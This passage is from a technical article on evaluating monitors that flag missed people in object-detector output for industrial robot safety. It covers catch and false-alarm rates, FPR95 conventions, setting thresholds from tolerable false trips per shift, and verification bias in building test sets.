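For LFA on KITTI with DETR, *C* is 0.79 and *F1* is 0.8762, so precision is about 0.984. Of every 1,000 error frames, LFA catches 790, and it raises about 13 false alarms. The last column of the table gives this false-alarm count for each monitor. The monitor that reads only the last stage catches 940 but raises 36 false alarms. With a more sensitive threshold, LFA might match or beat it. A buyer would need to know which of the two catches more at the same false-alarm rate, and the published figures don't show this.

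For BDD100K, AUROC gives at least a lower limit on the false-alarm rate. A more sensitive threshold never lowers the catch rate, so the curve stays at or above *C* everywhere to the right of the published threshold. The area under it is therefore at least *C* × (1 − *F*), which means that

*F* ≥ 1 − AUROC / *C*

LFA's 3 percent miss rate is much less impressive than it looks, because a monitor with an AUROC of 0.716 and a catch rate of 0.969 must raise false alarms on at least 26 percent of the frames without an error. At ten frames a second, that would be more than 9,000 false alarms in an hour without detector errors.

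Keser and Knoll explain the KITTI result differently. They write that DETR is so accurate there that error frames are rare, and that single-stage monitors can do well at one threshold under such conditions. Their scores are hard to reconcile with error frames being rare. By the same inequality, the monitor that reads only the last stage has a false-alarm rate of at least 5.3 percent. It raises only 36 false alarms for every 1,000 error frames, so there can be at most about 680 error-free frames for every 1,000 error frames, which would make error frames the majority. The scores could fit the explanation if F1 is an average over both kinds of frame instead of a score for error frames alone, but then the last column of the table is also wrong. Reporting the counts of caught errors, missed errors, false alarms and quiet frames would have prevented this ambiguity.

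### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent. It looks more useful than AUROC because it describes a single threshold, but researchers disagree about which images are the positives.

One convention treats familiar images as the positives. It goes back to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), in which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced the monitor ODIN. The threshold is set so that the monitor accepts 95 percent of familiar images, which makes the false-alarm rate 5 percent. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor wrongly accepts at that threshold, so the catch rate for unfamiliar images is 1 − FPR95.

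*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats unfamiliar images as the positives. The catch rate is therefore fixed at 95 percent of unfamiliar images, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar images that the monitor flags by mistake.

A published FPR95 of 0.30 can thus mean a catch rate of 70 percent with 5 percent false alarms, or a catch rate of 95 percent with 30 percent false alarms. The choice can even reverse a ranking, as it does for the two invented monitors (with misses in place of unfamiliar images):

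| Which frames are the positives | FPR95 of monitor A | FPR95 of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet frames, as in the ODIN convention | 0.38 | 0.875 |
| Frames with a miss, as in OpenOOD v1.5 | 0.875 | 0.38 |

A lower score is better, so monitor A ranks first under one convention and monitor B under the other. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it can't show which one a paper used.

The field has not settled on one definition of FPR95. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) took familiar images as the positives, and version 1.5 switched to unfamiliar images a year later. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the ODIN definition, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, treats FPR95 as a rate of false alarms on clean data.

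*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two conventions. It defines unfamiliar images as the positives but sets the threshold where the monitor accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones. Taken literally, this would make the false-positive rate 5 percent for every monitor, so the published values presumably follow the ODIN convention. To be safe, a reader needs to find the definition in each paper and, if it is ambiguous, check the evaluation code.

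Even with the right definition, FPR95 converts to a catch rate for missed people only if its positive or negative class is the detector's misses. Yatbaz and colleagues use it for detection errors. When their best lidar monitor catches 95 percent of frames with errors, it also raises false alarms on 75.9 percent of error-free frames. The ODIN convention fixes the false alarm rate at 5 percent, but at ten frames a second that is still 1,800 false alarms an hour.

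### Recall among accepted images

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, specifically to catch missed people. It compares two descriptions of the same photograph, one from the internal values of the person detector, a network called YOLOv8, and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. Because DINO was not trained to detect people, its description may capture a scene that the detector handles badly.

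The monitor combines the detector's values from three image scales, for small, medium and large objects, and relates them to DINO's description. Two small networks then turn the detector's and DINO's descriptions into vectors of 64 numbers each, and the monitor measures the angle between them. Training narrows the angle for photographs in which the detector found everybody and widens it for photographs with a missed person. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if the angle is too wide. Two random 64-number vectors are nearly always close to a right angle, so an image that neither network can interpret should trigger an alarm by default.

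The team used photographs of people from COCO, a large public dataset. It trained the monitor on 90 percent of 64,115 photographs and used the remaining 10 percent to find the threshold at which 5 percent of safe photographs would cause an alarm. On a separate set of test photographs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.929, while three OOD methods adapted to the same detector scored between 0.525 and 0.543. These results, from an actual person detector, are strong evidence that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to misses in ordinary images.

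The comparison is uneven because the new monitor learned from labelled misses, while the OOD methods saw only safe photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and point to fairer comparisons with methods that learned from the same labels. One that used only DINO's description did much worse. Another used the same combined features but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, and it came within a percentage point of the new monitor. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the labels and the combination of two networks, and little from the angle.

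For the main result, the monitor rejects some photographs and accepts the rest. The detector finds 64.3 percent of the labelled people across all photographs, and 84.5 percent of those in accepted photographs. The catch rate is the share of the people the detector missed who are in rejected photographs, not the 84.5 percent found in accepted ones.

The paper also reports a 56.6 percent reduction in missed people. This compares two miss rates, 35.7 percent over all photographs and 15.5 percent among the accepted ones:

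(35.7 − 15.5) / 35.7 = 56.6%

This isn't the catch rate either, because the accepted photographs contain fewer people than the full set. With *n* for the number of people in accepted photographs, the counts are as follows. The test set has 10,777 labelled people, of whom the detector misses 35.7 percent, or about 3,847. In the accepted photographs it misses 0.155 × *n*. Everyone else it misses is in a rejected photograph, so

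*C* = 1 − 0.155 × *n* / 3,847

If *n* were 10,777, the catch rate would be 56.6 percent. But that would mean the monitor rejected no photograph with a person in it, so the true rate must be higher.

The paper does not state *n*, but it is at most about 8,200. The detector finds about 6,930 people in the whole test set, so the 84.5 percent of *n* that it finds in the accepted photographs cannot exceed 6,930.

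| People in accepted photographs (*n*) | Of these, missed by the detector | Share of all missed people in rejected photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 (the maximum) | 1,271 | 67% |
| 7,000 | 1,085 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 775 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 465 | 88% |

Therefore, at least about 67 percent of the missed people were in rejected photographs. The figure would be that low only if the detector had found nobody in the rejected photographs. That is unrealistic, since the threshold also rejects roughly one safe photograph in twenty, so the real figure is probably well above 67 percent. Calculating it exactly would require the number of labelled people in the accepted photographs.

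This bound is more informative than the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.929 does not guarantee any catch rate above zero at false-alarm rates below 7.1 percent, and the monitor runs at about 5 percent. For ViM, the best of the three OOD methods on this measure, recall among accepted photographs is 65.5 percent. The same calculation then guarantees a catch rate of only 5 percent, which random alarms on 5 percent of photographs would also achieve.

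A catch rate of 67 percent or more at 5 percent false alarms is a good result for a monitor of missed people. But it counts people in single photographs, and every missed person in a rejected photograph counts as caught, so rejecting one crowd scene with ten missed spectators adds ten catches. Crowded photographs are also more likely to contain a miss, so part of the monitor's success may come from recognizing crowds, which would be of little use in a hall with two workers.

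The team also tried the monitor, with the same threshold, on six collections of unusual images. For photographs with rain, snow or fog, recall among accepted images rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, which implies a catch rate of at least 22 percent. Averaged over all six collections, which include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, recall was 34.2 percent with the monitor and 29.1 percent without it. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both ordinary photographs and new visual domains, but its results table contradicts the figure for new domains. The OOD methods were more competitive on these collections, and ViM beat the new monitor on sketches. This makes sense, since drawings look so different from photographs that a detector trained on photographs often fails on them.

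### Does "up to 9" times fewer misses convert?

Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, trained a second detector to find body parts, such as heads, hands and lower legs. If it finds a part outside every box drawn by the person detector, the monitor flags a missed person. This could help with the worker behind a pallet, whose head and arms may still be visible when the whole body no longer looks like a person.

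They compared this with a baseline in which the second detector also looks for whole people. The abstract says that body parts reduce the number of missed people "by factors of up to 9" compared with the baseline. If the monitor left only one ninth of the misses uncaught, its catch rate would be 89 percent. The detailed results show that the claim means something else. The factor of 9 comes from one person detector, Cascade R-CNN, on COCO photographs:

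| Monitor | Missed people flagged | Ghost body parts | Balance | Alarms on images with a missed person | Alarms on images without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector (baseline) | 138 | 19 | 119 | 132 of 3,903 (3.4%) | 20 of 7,788 (0.3%) |
| Separate body-part detector | 1,768 | 689 | 1,079 | 1,651 of 3,903 (42%) | 440 of 7,788 (5.6%) |
| One network for people and parts | 2,477 | 833 | 1,644 | 2,069 of 3,975 (52%) | 475 of 7,716 (6.2%) |

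A ghost body part is one that the monitor reports where there is no person. Schwaiger and colleagues subtract the ghosts from the missed people that the monitor flags, and call the result the balance. The balance is 1,079 with body parts and 119 for the baseline, a ratio of about 9. This factor compares the net benefit of two monitors. It is not a reduction in missed people, and it does not convert to a catch rate. Subtracting ghosts also gives one false alarm the same weight as one missed person, which few safety assessors would accept.

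The last two columns are far more useful, because they give a complete operating point. (The false-alarm rates follow from the number of alarms and the size of the test set, which the paper states.) With a separate body-part detector, the monitor raises an alarm on 42 percent of the images with a missed person and on 5.6 percent of the others. The number of images with an uncaught miss falls from 3,771 with the baseline to 2,252, a factor of 1.7. The catch rate per missed person cannot be much higher than the rate per image. It is at most 45 percent, because the monitor flags 1,768 people and the 3,903 images with a miss contain at least 3,903 missed people.

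The two monitors also run at different false-alarm rates, which exaggerates the gap between their catch rates. The baseline raises very few alarms of any kind. If it raised extra alarms at random until its false-alarm rate matched the other monitor's 5.6 percent, its catch rate would rise from 3.4 percent to about 9 percent. Even after this adjustment, body parts are clearly the better source of evidence.

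The third monitor in the table does better still, catching 52 percent of misses with 6.2 percent false alarms. It uses a single network, trained on people and body parts together, so it needs no second detector. Its catch rate is not strictly comparable with the others because this network also replaces the original person detector and so misses different people.

Results also vary with the detector. With YOLOX, a different person detector, the separate body-part detector catches 40 percent of misses at 2.7 percent false alarms. On photographs from a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, the same design with Cascade R-CNN catches 38 percent at 7.8 percent false alarms.

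At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent would mean about 2,000 frames with a false alarm every hour. The monitor outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", with no score to compare with a threshold. To reduce false alarms by giving up some catches, its designers would have to adjust the two detectors' confidence thresholds, or how much a body part must overlap a person box, and then measure both rates again.

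## Setting the alarm threshold at a tolerable false-trip rate

The threshold determines how often the machine stops needlessly, so the site's operators first state how many false trips they can accept per hour or per shift. The evaluator converts this number into a rate per frame and picks the most sensitive threshold that stays within it on recordings in which the detector missed nobody. The evaluator then freezes the threshold and measures the catch rate on other recordings. Many papers do the reverse and fix the catch rate first.

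### How many false trips people accept

There is good evidence that people disable safeguards that get in their way. Between 2020 and 2022 the German accident insurers' association, DGUV, surveyed 839 people, most of them occupational safety professionals. On average they estimated that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent (DGUV, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*). The usual reason is that the safeguard slows a task down or prevents it. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues consulted about 1,000 experts, and DGUV gives the resulting estimate as at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines. Both figures are mostly based on impressions rather than counts, and the two surveys differ too much to show whether bypassing has declined.

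Light barriers and similar devices, the nearest equivalent to a person detector, did best in the later survey. Only 14.9 percent of respondents said that workers bypass them frequently or permanently, compared with 45.4 percent for movable guards. DGUV explains that people find them less of a hindrance than other safeguards. A monitor that stopped the arm every few minutes would lose this advantage.

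Construction machines carry cameras and other sensors that warn the driver of people nearby. Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues interviewed seven suppliers of these devices in Canada for *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers* (2026). All seven said that too many alarms in the cab were the main reason customers asked for changes after installation. *Preventing site vehicle-pedestrian collisions* (2017), a presentation by INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, mentions a buzzer that somebody disconnected for the same reason.

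Ung, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and Adoption of AI-Based Camera Systems for Pedestrian Detection*, studied twelve machines with AI cameras. Some operators ignored the alerts, and others relied on them too much. Operators also complained about alerts when the machine was standing still. A robot arm can avoid this kind of false trip without losing any catches, because an alarm while the arm is stationary only has to keep it from starting.

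None of these studies measured how many false trips per hour people will put up with, and testing standards don't settle the question. *An Overview of Methods and Parameters to Evaluate Detection Performance* (Bickson, Homer and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed tests of collision warning systems for the US institute NIOSH, lists the lack of test methods for false positives as a gap. Under SAE J1741, one of the standards it describes, a device passes if it reacts to harmless objects, such as cinder blocks, in fewer than 10 percent of trials. A truck with a device that passes could still have nearly 20 false alarms in a shift if it drove past 200 such objects.

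The site therefore has to choose its own tolerable false-trip rate, and it can reasonably start from lost production. If a worker needs two minutes to check the area and restart the arm, one false trip in an eight-hour shift stops the arm for 0.4 percent of the shift, and five an hour stop it for a sixth of the shift.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated such a limit for simulated robot arms. Their monitors predict that the arm will fail at its task, and an alarm makes it start again. This saves time if the attempt would have failed and wastes time if it would have succeeded. With a simple monitor that reacts when the arm stops making progress, the alarms wasted more time than they saved once they interrupted more than 1.01 percent of the successful attempts. With a second control model, the limit was 0.45 percent. The team had set the monitor's threshold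 to interrupt 5 percent. A safety stop also prevents injuries, so a site can't consider only production time, but it clearly can't assume that the conventional 5 percent is tolerable.

### From trips per shift to a rate per frame

At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the 5 percent false-alarm rate that is common in papers flags 1,800 of them. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 frames. If the frames are independent, a site that accepts one false trip per shift can allow only one flagged frame in 288,000, or about 0.00035 percent. For *R* false trips per hour and *f* frames per second, the permitted rate per frame is

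*F* = *R* / (3,600 × *f*)

However, false alarms usually come in runs. If low sun shines into the lens for 30 seconds, the monitor may flag 300 frames in a row, but an arm that waits for somebody to reset it stops only once. With an average run of *L* frames, the permitted rate is *L* times higher:

*F* = *R* × *L* / (3,600 × *f*)

If a run lasts five seconds on average, *L* is 50. The 1,800 flagged frames then cause 36 false trips an hour, and a site that accepts one false trip per shift can allow one flagged frame in 5,760. Run length depends on the site and the threshold, so this formula gives only a first estimate. It is safer to replay the recordings through the machine's own stop and restart logic and count the stops, because an arm that restarts by itself after a second might stop repeatedly during the same 30 seconds of sun.

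*Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a study of detecting movements by radio, similarly reports false alarms per minute of event-free time. After each alarm, the system pauses before it can raise another. The pause does no harm while the arm is stopped. But if an alarm only slows the arm, the monitor can't catch a miss that begins during the pause, so the evaluator has to count it as uncaught.

### Requiring several alarms before a stop

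The system can wait to stop the arm until the monitor has flagged *k* of the last *n* frames, which filters out isolated false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 5 percent of quiet frames and 60 percent of the frames in a miss, each independently of the others. As in the earlier example of the arm, an alarm counts as a catch only if it comes within the first eight frames of the miss.

| Flagged frames needed for a stop | False trips per eight-hour shift | Misses caught in time |
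|---|---|---|
| Any one | 13,680 | 99.9% |
| 3 in a row | 34 | 60% |
| 4 in a row | 1.7 | 34% |
| 5 in a row | 0.09 | 17% |
| 6 of the last 8 | 0.08 | 32% |

Requiring five flagged frames in a row cuts false trips to about one in twelve shifts, but the monitor then catches only a sixth of the misses. Requiring six of the last eight is clearly better. It causes about as many false trips and catches almost twice as many misses, because one unflagged frame doesn't reset the count.

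Real false trips will fall less steeply than in the table, since a half-second filter does not remove a false alarm that lasts 30 seconds. The effect on catches also depends on how steady the alarms are. A monitor that flags every frame once it has detected a miss will still stop the arm, but later, which can be too late. In the earlier log of four encounters, the monitor first reacted to the crouching worker in the sixth frame of the miss and then flagged every frame. If the rule requires three flagged frames in a row, the arm would stop in the eighth frame, just in time. If it requires four, the arm would stop in the ninth, and the only catch in the log would become an uncaught miss.

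Process plants have long used filters of this kind, called delay-timers, to reduce nuisance alarms. They also use deadbands, which clear an alarm only when the signal has fallen some way below the level that raised it. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen) calculates the delay that each technique adds and proposes a design procedure that balances this delay against false and missed alarms. A monitor for a robot arm can tolerate less delay, because a stop after the deadline doesn't protect the worker. The evaluator should choose the filter and the threshold together, since combining a more sensitive threshold with a stricter filter may raise or lower the fraction of misses caught at the same false-trip rate.

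A fatal accident in 2018 shows how dangerous such a delay can be. One of Uber's automated test cars struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software suppressed emergency braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. The developers had added this pause because they were worried about false alarms. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so only 0.2 seconds remained when the pause ended. The software had also been slow to recognize the emergency. The car's radar registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but for more than four seconds the software didn't predict that their paths would cross.

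### A lidar monitor's false alarms per hour

Yatbaz and colleagues published TRIM, a lidar monitor, in October 2026. They report its false-alarm rate at several catch rates, which makes it a useful test of these conversions. TRIM uses the internal values of CenterPoint, a detector for cars. It summarizes each channel of a layer by five statistics (the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles). A small network takes these statistics from four successive frames as input. The best version uses two early blocks of the detector's backbone.

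The test data are 6,019 frames from nuScenes. The detector misses a road user in 918 of them, but that road user may not be a person, so none of the results is a catch rate for people. The right-hand column below gives the number of false alarms in an hour at ten frames a second if the detector misses nothing.

| Error frames caught | False-alarm rate per frame | Falsely flagged frames per hour |
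|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 8,600 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 18,100 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 23,100 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 27,300 |
| 99% | more than 90% | more than 32,400 |

TRIM does better than random alarms, but none of these settings comes close to one false trip per shift. Even if each run of false alarms lasted a minute, the most lenient setting would stop the machine 14 times an hour. Yatbaz and colleagues regard TRIM as a supplement to other evidence, not an alarm to use by itself.

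TRIM's catch rate at one false trip per shift is unknown, and the test set is too small to measure it. The set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total, and one false trip in 50 minutes is already almost ten per shift.

The study also tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score in a frame is low. It did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436 against 0.704 for TRIM, and at the threshold the team had chosen on separate data, it flagged 99 percent of the error-free frames. This is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score. The same could happen in a production hall if the detector gave a high score to a worker in plain view but missed another behind a pallet.

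### Which recordings to use for the threshold

For each catch rate in its table, TRIM chooses the threshold that reaches that rate on the test data and reports the false-alarm rate on the same data. On site, the evaluator has to fix the threshold beforehand, and both rates may be different on new data.

The recordings used to set the threshold should come from normal operation at the site, and the evaluator should check against a reference channel that the detector missed nobody. They should include the harmless events most likely to disturb the monitor, such as passing vehicles, low sun and a dirty lens. The evaluator replays them at each candidate threshold, with the filter and restart logic in place, and counts the false trips. A limit of one false trip per eight hours allows ten in 80 hours of recordings. The evaluator should aim for fewer, because a threshold that just meets the limit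 on these recordings will often produce too many false trips on others. Conformal calibration is a more formal method that derives the threshold from the ranked scores in such recordings, but its guarantee depends on future data resembling them. The test recordings should come from different days from those used to set the threshold, because neighbouring frames are too alike to give an independent test.

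It might seem better to include examples of misses, or of unusual conditions, when setting the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They used 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and exposed each to nine threats, which were new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold on four different collections of images:

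- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat itself
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- all of these together

They then measured how well the monitor separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers on a mixture of ordinary images and the threat, kept separate from the tuning images. Unsurprisingly, tuning on ordinary images plus the threat itself worked best, but a monitor is supposed to handle threats that nobody foresaw. Examples of other threats didn't make up for the missing one. When each tuning set was used with its better tuning method, ordinary images alone did as well as or better than the mixture with other threats, depending on the measure. Once the tuning set included the eight other threats, adding the tested threat made no detectable difference.

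The following results are for one distance monitor and one adversarial attack. This case isn't typical, because Dang and colleagues picked it for the large difference between the thresholds.

| Images used to set the threshold | Errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary images and the same attack | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

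Only the threshold changes between rows; the monitor, the test images and the AUROC (0.848) stay the same. The eight other threats included strange images that the classifier still classified correctly. The tuning method set a less sensitive threshold to avoid rejecting these images, so the monitor missed more of the errors the attack caused.

These thresholds maximize the geometric mean of the catch rate and the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts, √(*C* × (1 − *F*)). That measure is unsuitable for a site with a limit on false trips, since even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would flag about 5,700 frames an hour. Setting the threshold from the false-trip limit requires no examples of misses, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess which threats will occur. The catch rate may still be lower for a threat absent from the test recordings.

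The false-trip rate can also change between the tuning data and the test data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds to interrupt 5 percent of successful attempts. On new attempts, the progress monitor interrupted 7.25 percent with one control model and 7.04 percent with the other, while a monitor that reads the control model's internal values interrupted 26.5 percent. The team tested that second monitor on held-out tasks, whereas the progress monitor was tuned and tested on the same tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A new product on the line, or a new hall, could similarly raise a person monitor's false-trip rate.

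Retraining the monitor can also shift the false-alarm rate. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM three times from different random starting values and kept the threshold at 0.5. The false-alarm rate averaged 37 percent with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the catch rate averaged 66 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the monitor or the detector changes, the evaluator therefore has to set the threshold again before measuring the catch rate.

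### Checking the false-trip rate itself

The last step before relying on the operating point is to check that the frozen threshold keeps to the site's limit on new recordings. If false trips occur independently at an average of *R* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*RT*). At the limit of one per eight hours, this probability falls to 5 percent when

*T* = 8 × ln 20 ≈ 24 hours

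So 24 operating hours without a false trip support the claim "at most one per eight hours" at 95 percent confidence. Each false trip during the test means that the same claim needs more hours:

| False trips observed | Operating hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 62 |

The evaluator should fix the length of the test in advance, because extending it after every false trip gives a bad monitor extra chances to pass. A good monitor can also easily fail a short test. One that averages a false trip every 24 hours, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a 24-hour test without one. An 80-hour test can allow up to four false trips at the same confidence, and this monitor would pass it about three times in four.

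Only hours when the machine is running count toward the false-trip rate, and somebody has to check each stop against the reference channel to tell false trips from catches. Low sun might cause five false trips on one clear morning and none in the next two weeks, so 24 hours of testing under an overcast sky would be a poor guide to the rate over a year. In earlier NIOSH trials that Bickson and colleagues describe, sensor-based warning systems gave more nuisance alarms in congested workplaces, so the test should also include the busiest shifts.

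If the monitor fails, the evaluator can choose a less sensitive threshold and try again, but must use fresh recordings. Each extra attempt makes a pass weaker evidence, because a monitor whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one 24-hour test but a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three. The evaluator should therefore report every attempt, including failures.

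## Building a test set with enough real misses

The better the detector, the fewer misses there are to test the monitor on. To show at 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 percent of dangerous misses, an evaluator needs 299 of them, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector misses a person in one encounter out of 10,000, collecting 299 misses takes about three million encounters, or more than 16 years in a hall with 500 encounters a day. If the detector missed people one-tenth as often, it would take more than 160 years.

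Somebody also has to find the misses among the encounters that went well. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how long people take to label pedestrians in the KITTI driving dataset. Drawing a box took 44 seconds on average. Their most careful procedure, which combines several people's boxes with dozens of answers about what each box contains, took nearly four minutes. At one box per encounter, labeling three million encounters would take about 37,000 hours with the quick method and about 190,000 with the careful one.

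### Where real misses come from

Only a random sample of ordinary recordings contains misses in their natural proportions, at least for the site and period recorded. But 30,000 fully labelled encounters would contain about three misses. Evaluators therefore use other sources, each of which distorts the measured catch rate.

The most productive way to find misses is usually a search. A program ranks the recorded encounters by how likely they are to contain a miss, and people review the top of the list. Suppose three million encounters contain 300 misses, and the search puts 270 of them in its top 1 percent. Reviewing those 30,000 encounters is feasible. The other 30 misses are spread over 2.97 million encounters, and reviewers would have to check about 280,000 of these for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. If the monitor catches 95 percent of the misses that the search finds and none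 of the others, its true catch rate is 85.5 percent, but the rate measured on a test set built from the search results will be 95 percent.

Searching for misses can produce a test set that favors the monitor, because searches and monitors often use the same evidence. For example, a search for people whose boxes flicker on and off will mostly find misses with flicker, and a monitor that reacts to flicker will do well on them.

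Staged trials can produce hundreds of misses in a few days. Kurzidem and colleagues built their test set this way, in a lab set up like a production hall. They looked for situations in which detectors struggle and went back to record more of each new one they found. A team that stages trials can cover every pose, garment, light level and kind of occlusion it can think of, and it knows where the actors are without searching for them. However, the team also decides how often each difficulty occurs. There are also few actors, and somebody who crouches on request may hold the pose longer and more visibly than a worker picking up a dropped screw.

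Incident records contain misses that had consequences, including some with causes nobody would have staged. If the monitor was already in use, though, the records make its catch rate look too low. When it catches a miss, the machine stops and there may be nothing to report, so the records mainly contain the misses it did not catch. They are more useful for designing staged trials than for calculating the catch rate.

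Altered images, simulators and weaker stand-in detectors can supply thousands of misses, but those misses are artificial, so they can't replace real ones.

### Finding misses without labelling everything

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) showed early on, in *Failing to Learn*, that a program can find misses in unlabelled recordings. They looked for two kinds of inconsistency in car detectors' output. The first is between successive frames. A tracker can follow a patch of the image from frame to frame without knowing what it shows. If it is still following a car where the detector now marks nothing, the detector has probably missed the car. The second is between the two images from a stereo camera, which show nearly the same scene. The program shifts each detection in the right image to the matching position in the left one and checks for a box there.

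Many of these inconsistencies are not real misses, because trackers drift and the shift is often wrong for small objects. The team therefore trained a classifier, using only images rendered by a video game, to pick out the real misses from features such as position, size and overlap with neighbouring detections. On real KITTI recordings, its average precision was as high as 0.94, compared with 0.87 for accepting every inconsistency with the same detector. A score of 1 would mean that the classifier ranked every real miss above every other inconsistency.

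These scores cover only the inconsistencies that the program found, so they don't measure what share of all missed cars it can find. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, which is that the program has nothing to compare if the detector never marks an object. In a hall, that object could be a worker who crouches behind a pallet for the whole recording.

*A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) describes the usual sequence for automatic labelling, in which a detector processes the whole recording, a tracker links its detections over time, and a last step refines the boxes. Because labelling happens after recording, it can use a larger detector than the machine could run live, and the tracker can work both forwards and backwards in time. Suppose a worker bends down and the live detector misses them for two seconds. Tracking forwards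 from the last detection before the gap and backwards from the first one after it fills in the missing boxes. A live monitor can't do this because the later frames don't exist yet. CTRL, a system that tracks in both directions, is reported to be more accurate than human annotators on Waymo, a large driving dataset. However, that result covers labelled objects in general, and the few that a good detector misses are likely to be harder to label.

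A second viewpoint helps label people who are hidden from one camera. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses a drone's view from above to complete the labels for a lidar on the ground. In a hall, ceiling cameras can replace the drone. Kurzidem and colleagues mounted three above their robot arm, at different angles, so that if a person is hidden from one, the other two can compensate. But a camera that feeds the detector isn't an independent reference, so a site that uses all its cameras for detection needs an extra one for the test.

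People usually make the final labelling decision. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, the annotator started from automatic labels and corrected them against camera images. Starting from automatic labels saves time but can sway the annotator. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to classify objects with and without a suggested answer. Seeing a suggestion made people more likely to choose it in some collections of everyday photographs, but the effect was weak or absent in the KITTI driving dataset.

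In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that the cheapest form of review, a single question about whether the box contains a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. They conclude that low-quality review strategies add more errors than they remove. In a test set for a monitor, a false miss will usually count as one the monitor failed to catch. Several people should therefore judge each suspected miss without knowing whether the monitor raised an alarm.

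### The trap of reviewing only the alarms

Once a monitor is running, its alarms are a tempting place to look for misses, because they point straight to suspicious frames. Suppose the detector makes 100 misses and the monitor flags 60 of them. (For simplicity, each miss lasts one frame.) Reviewers check every alarm and a random 1 percent of the silent frames. They find all 60 caught misses but, on average, only 0.4 of the 40 uncaught ones. The naive catch rate is

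60 / (60 + 0.4) ≈ 99%

The remedy is to divide each miss by the probability that reviewers would check its frame. The 60 caught misses had a probability of 1, so they still count as 60. The 0.4 uncaught misses had a probability of 0.01, so they count as 40:

60 / (60 + 0.4 / 0.01) = 60%

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only for patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they rarely learn about the cancers that the test missed. In 1983 Begg and Greenes warned that leaving out unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy, and they derived corrections. Any such correction needs an assumption about how doctors chose the patients to verify. An evaluator of a monitor can avoid that assumption by choosing silent frames to check at random, so that each frame's probability of being chosen is known.

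The correction is right about the number of uncaught misses on average, but a single review can be far off. Nobody can find 0.4 of a miss, and the possible results in the example are these:

| Uncaught misses found | Probability | Weighted catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% |

None of them is near 60 percent, and the most likely one makes the monitor look perfect. Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in medicine in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (2008). In their invented example, 500 patients have a scan, and 40 of the 400 with normal results have a biopsy anyway. The corrected catch rate is 57 percent if five of those 40 have cancer, 87 percent if only one does, and 100 percent if none does. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants. It reported a corrected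 catch rate of 100 percent, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70 percent.

Reviewing more silent frames makes the estimate more reliable. If reviewers check a quarter of them, they will find about ten of the 40 uncaught misses. About four times in five, they will find between seven and 13, which gives an estimated catch rate between 54 and 68 percent. They can save effort by checking a larger share of the frames in which a miss is more likely, such as those where a second sensor registered something. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of Begg and Greenes's method for cases like this, in which several tests can trigger a review. But every silent frame must have a known, nonzero chance of review, because weighting cannot account for misses in frames that had no chance of being checked.

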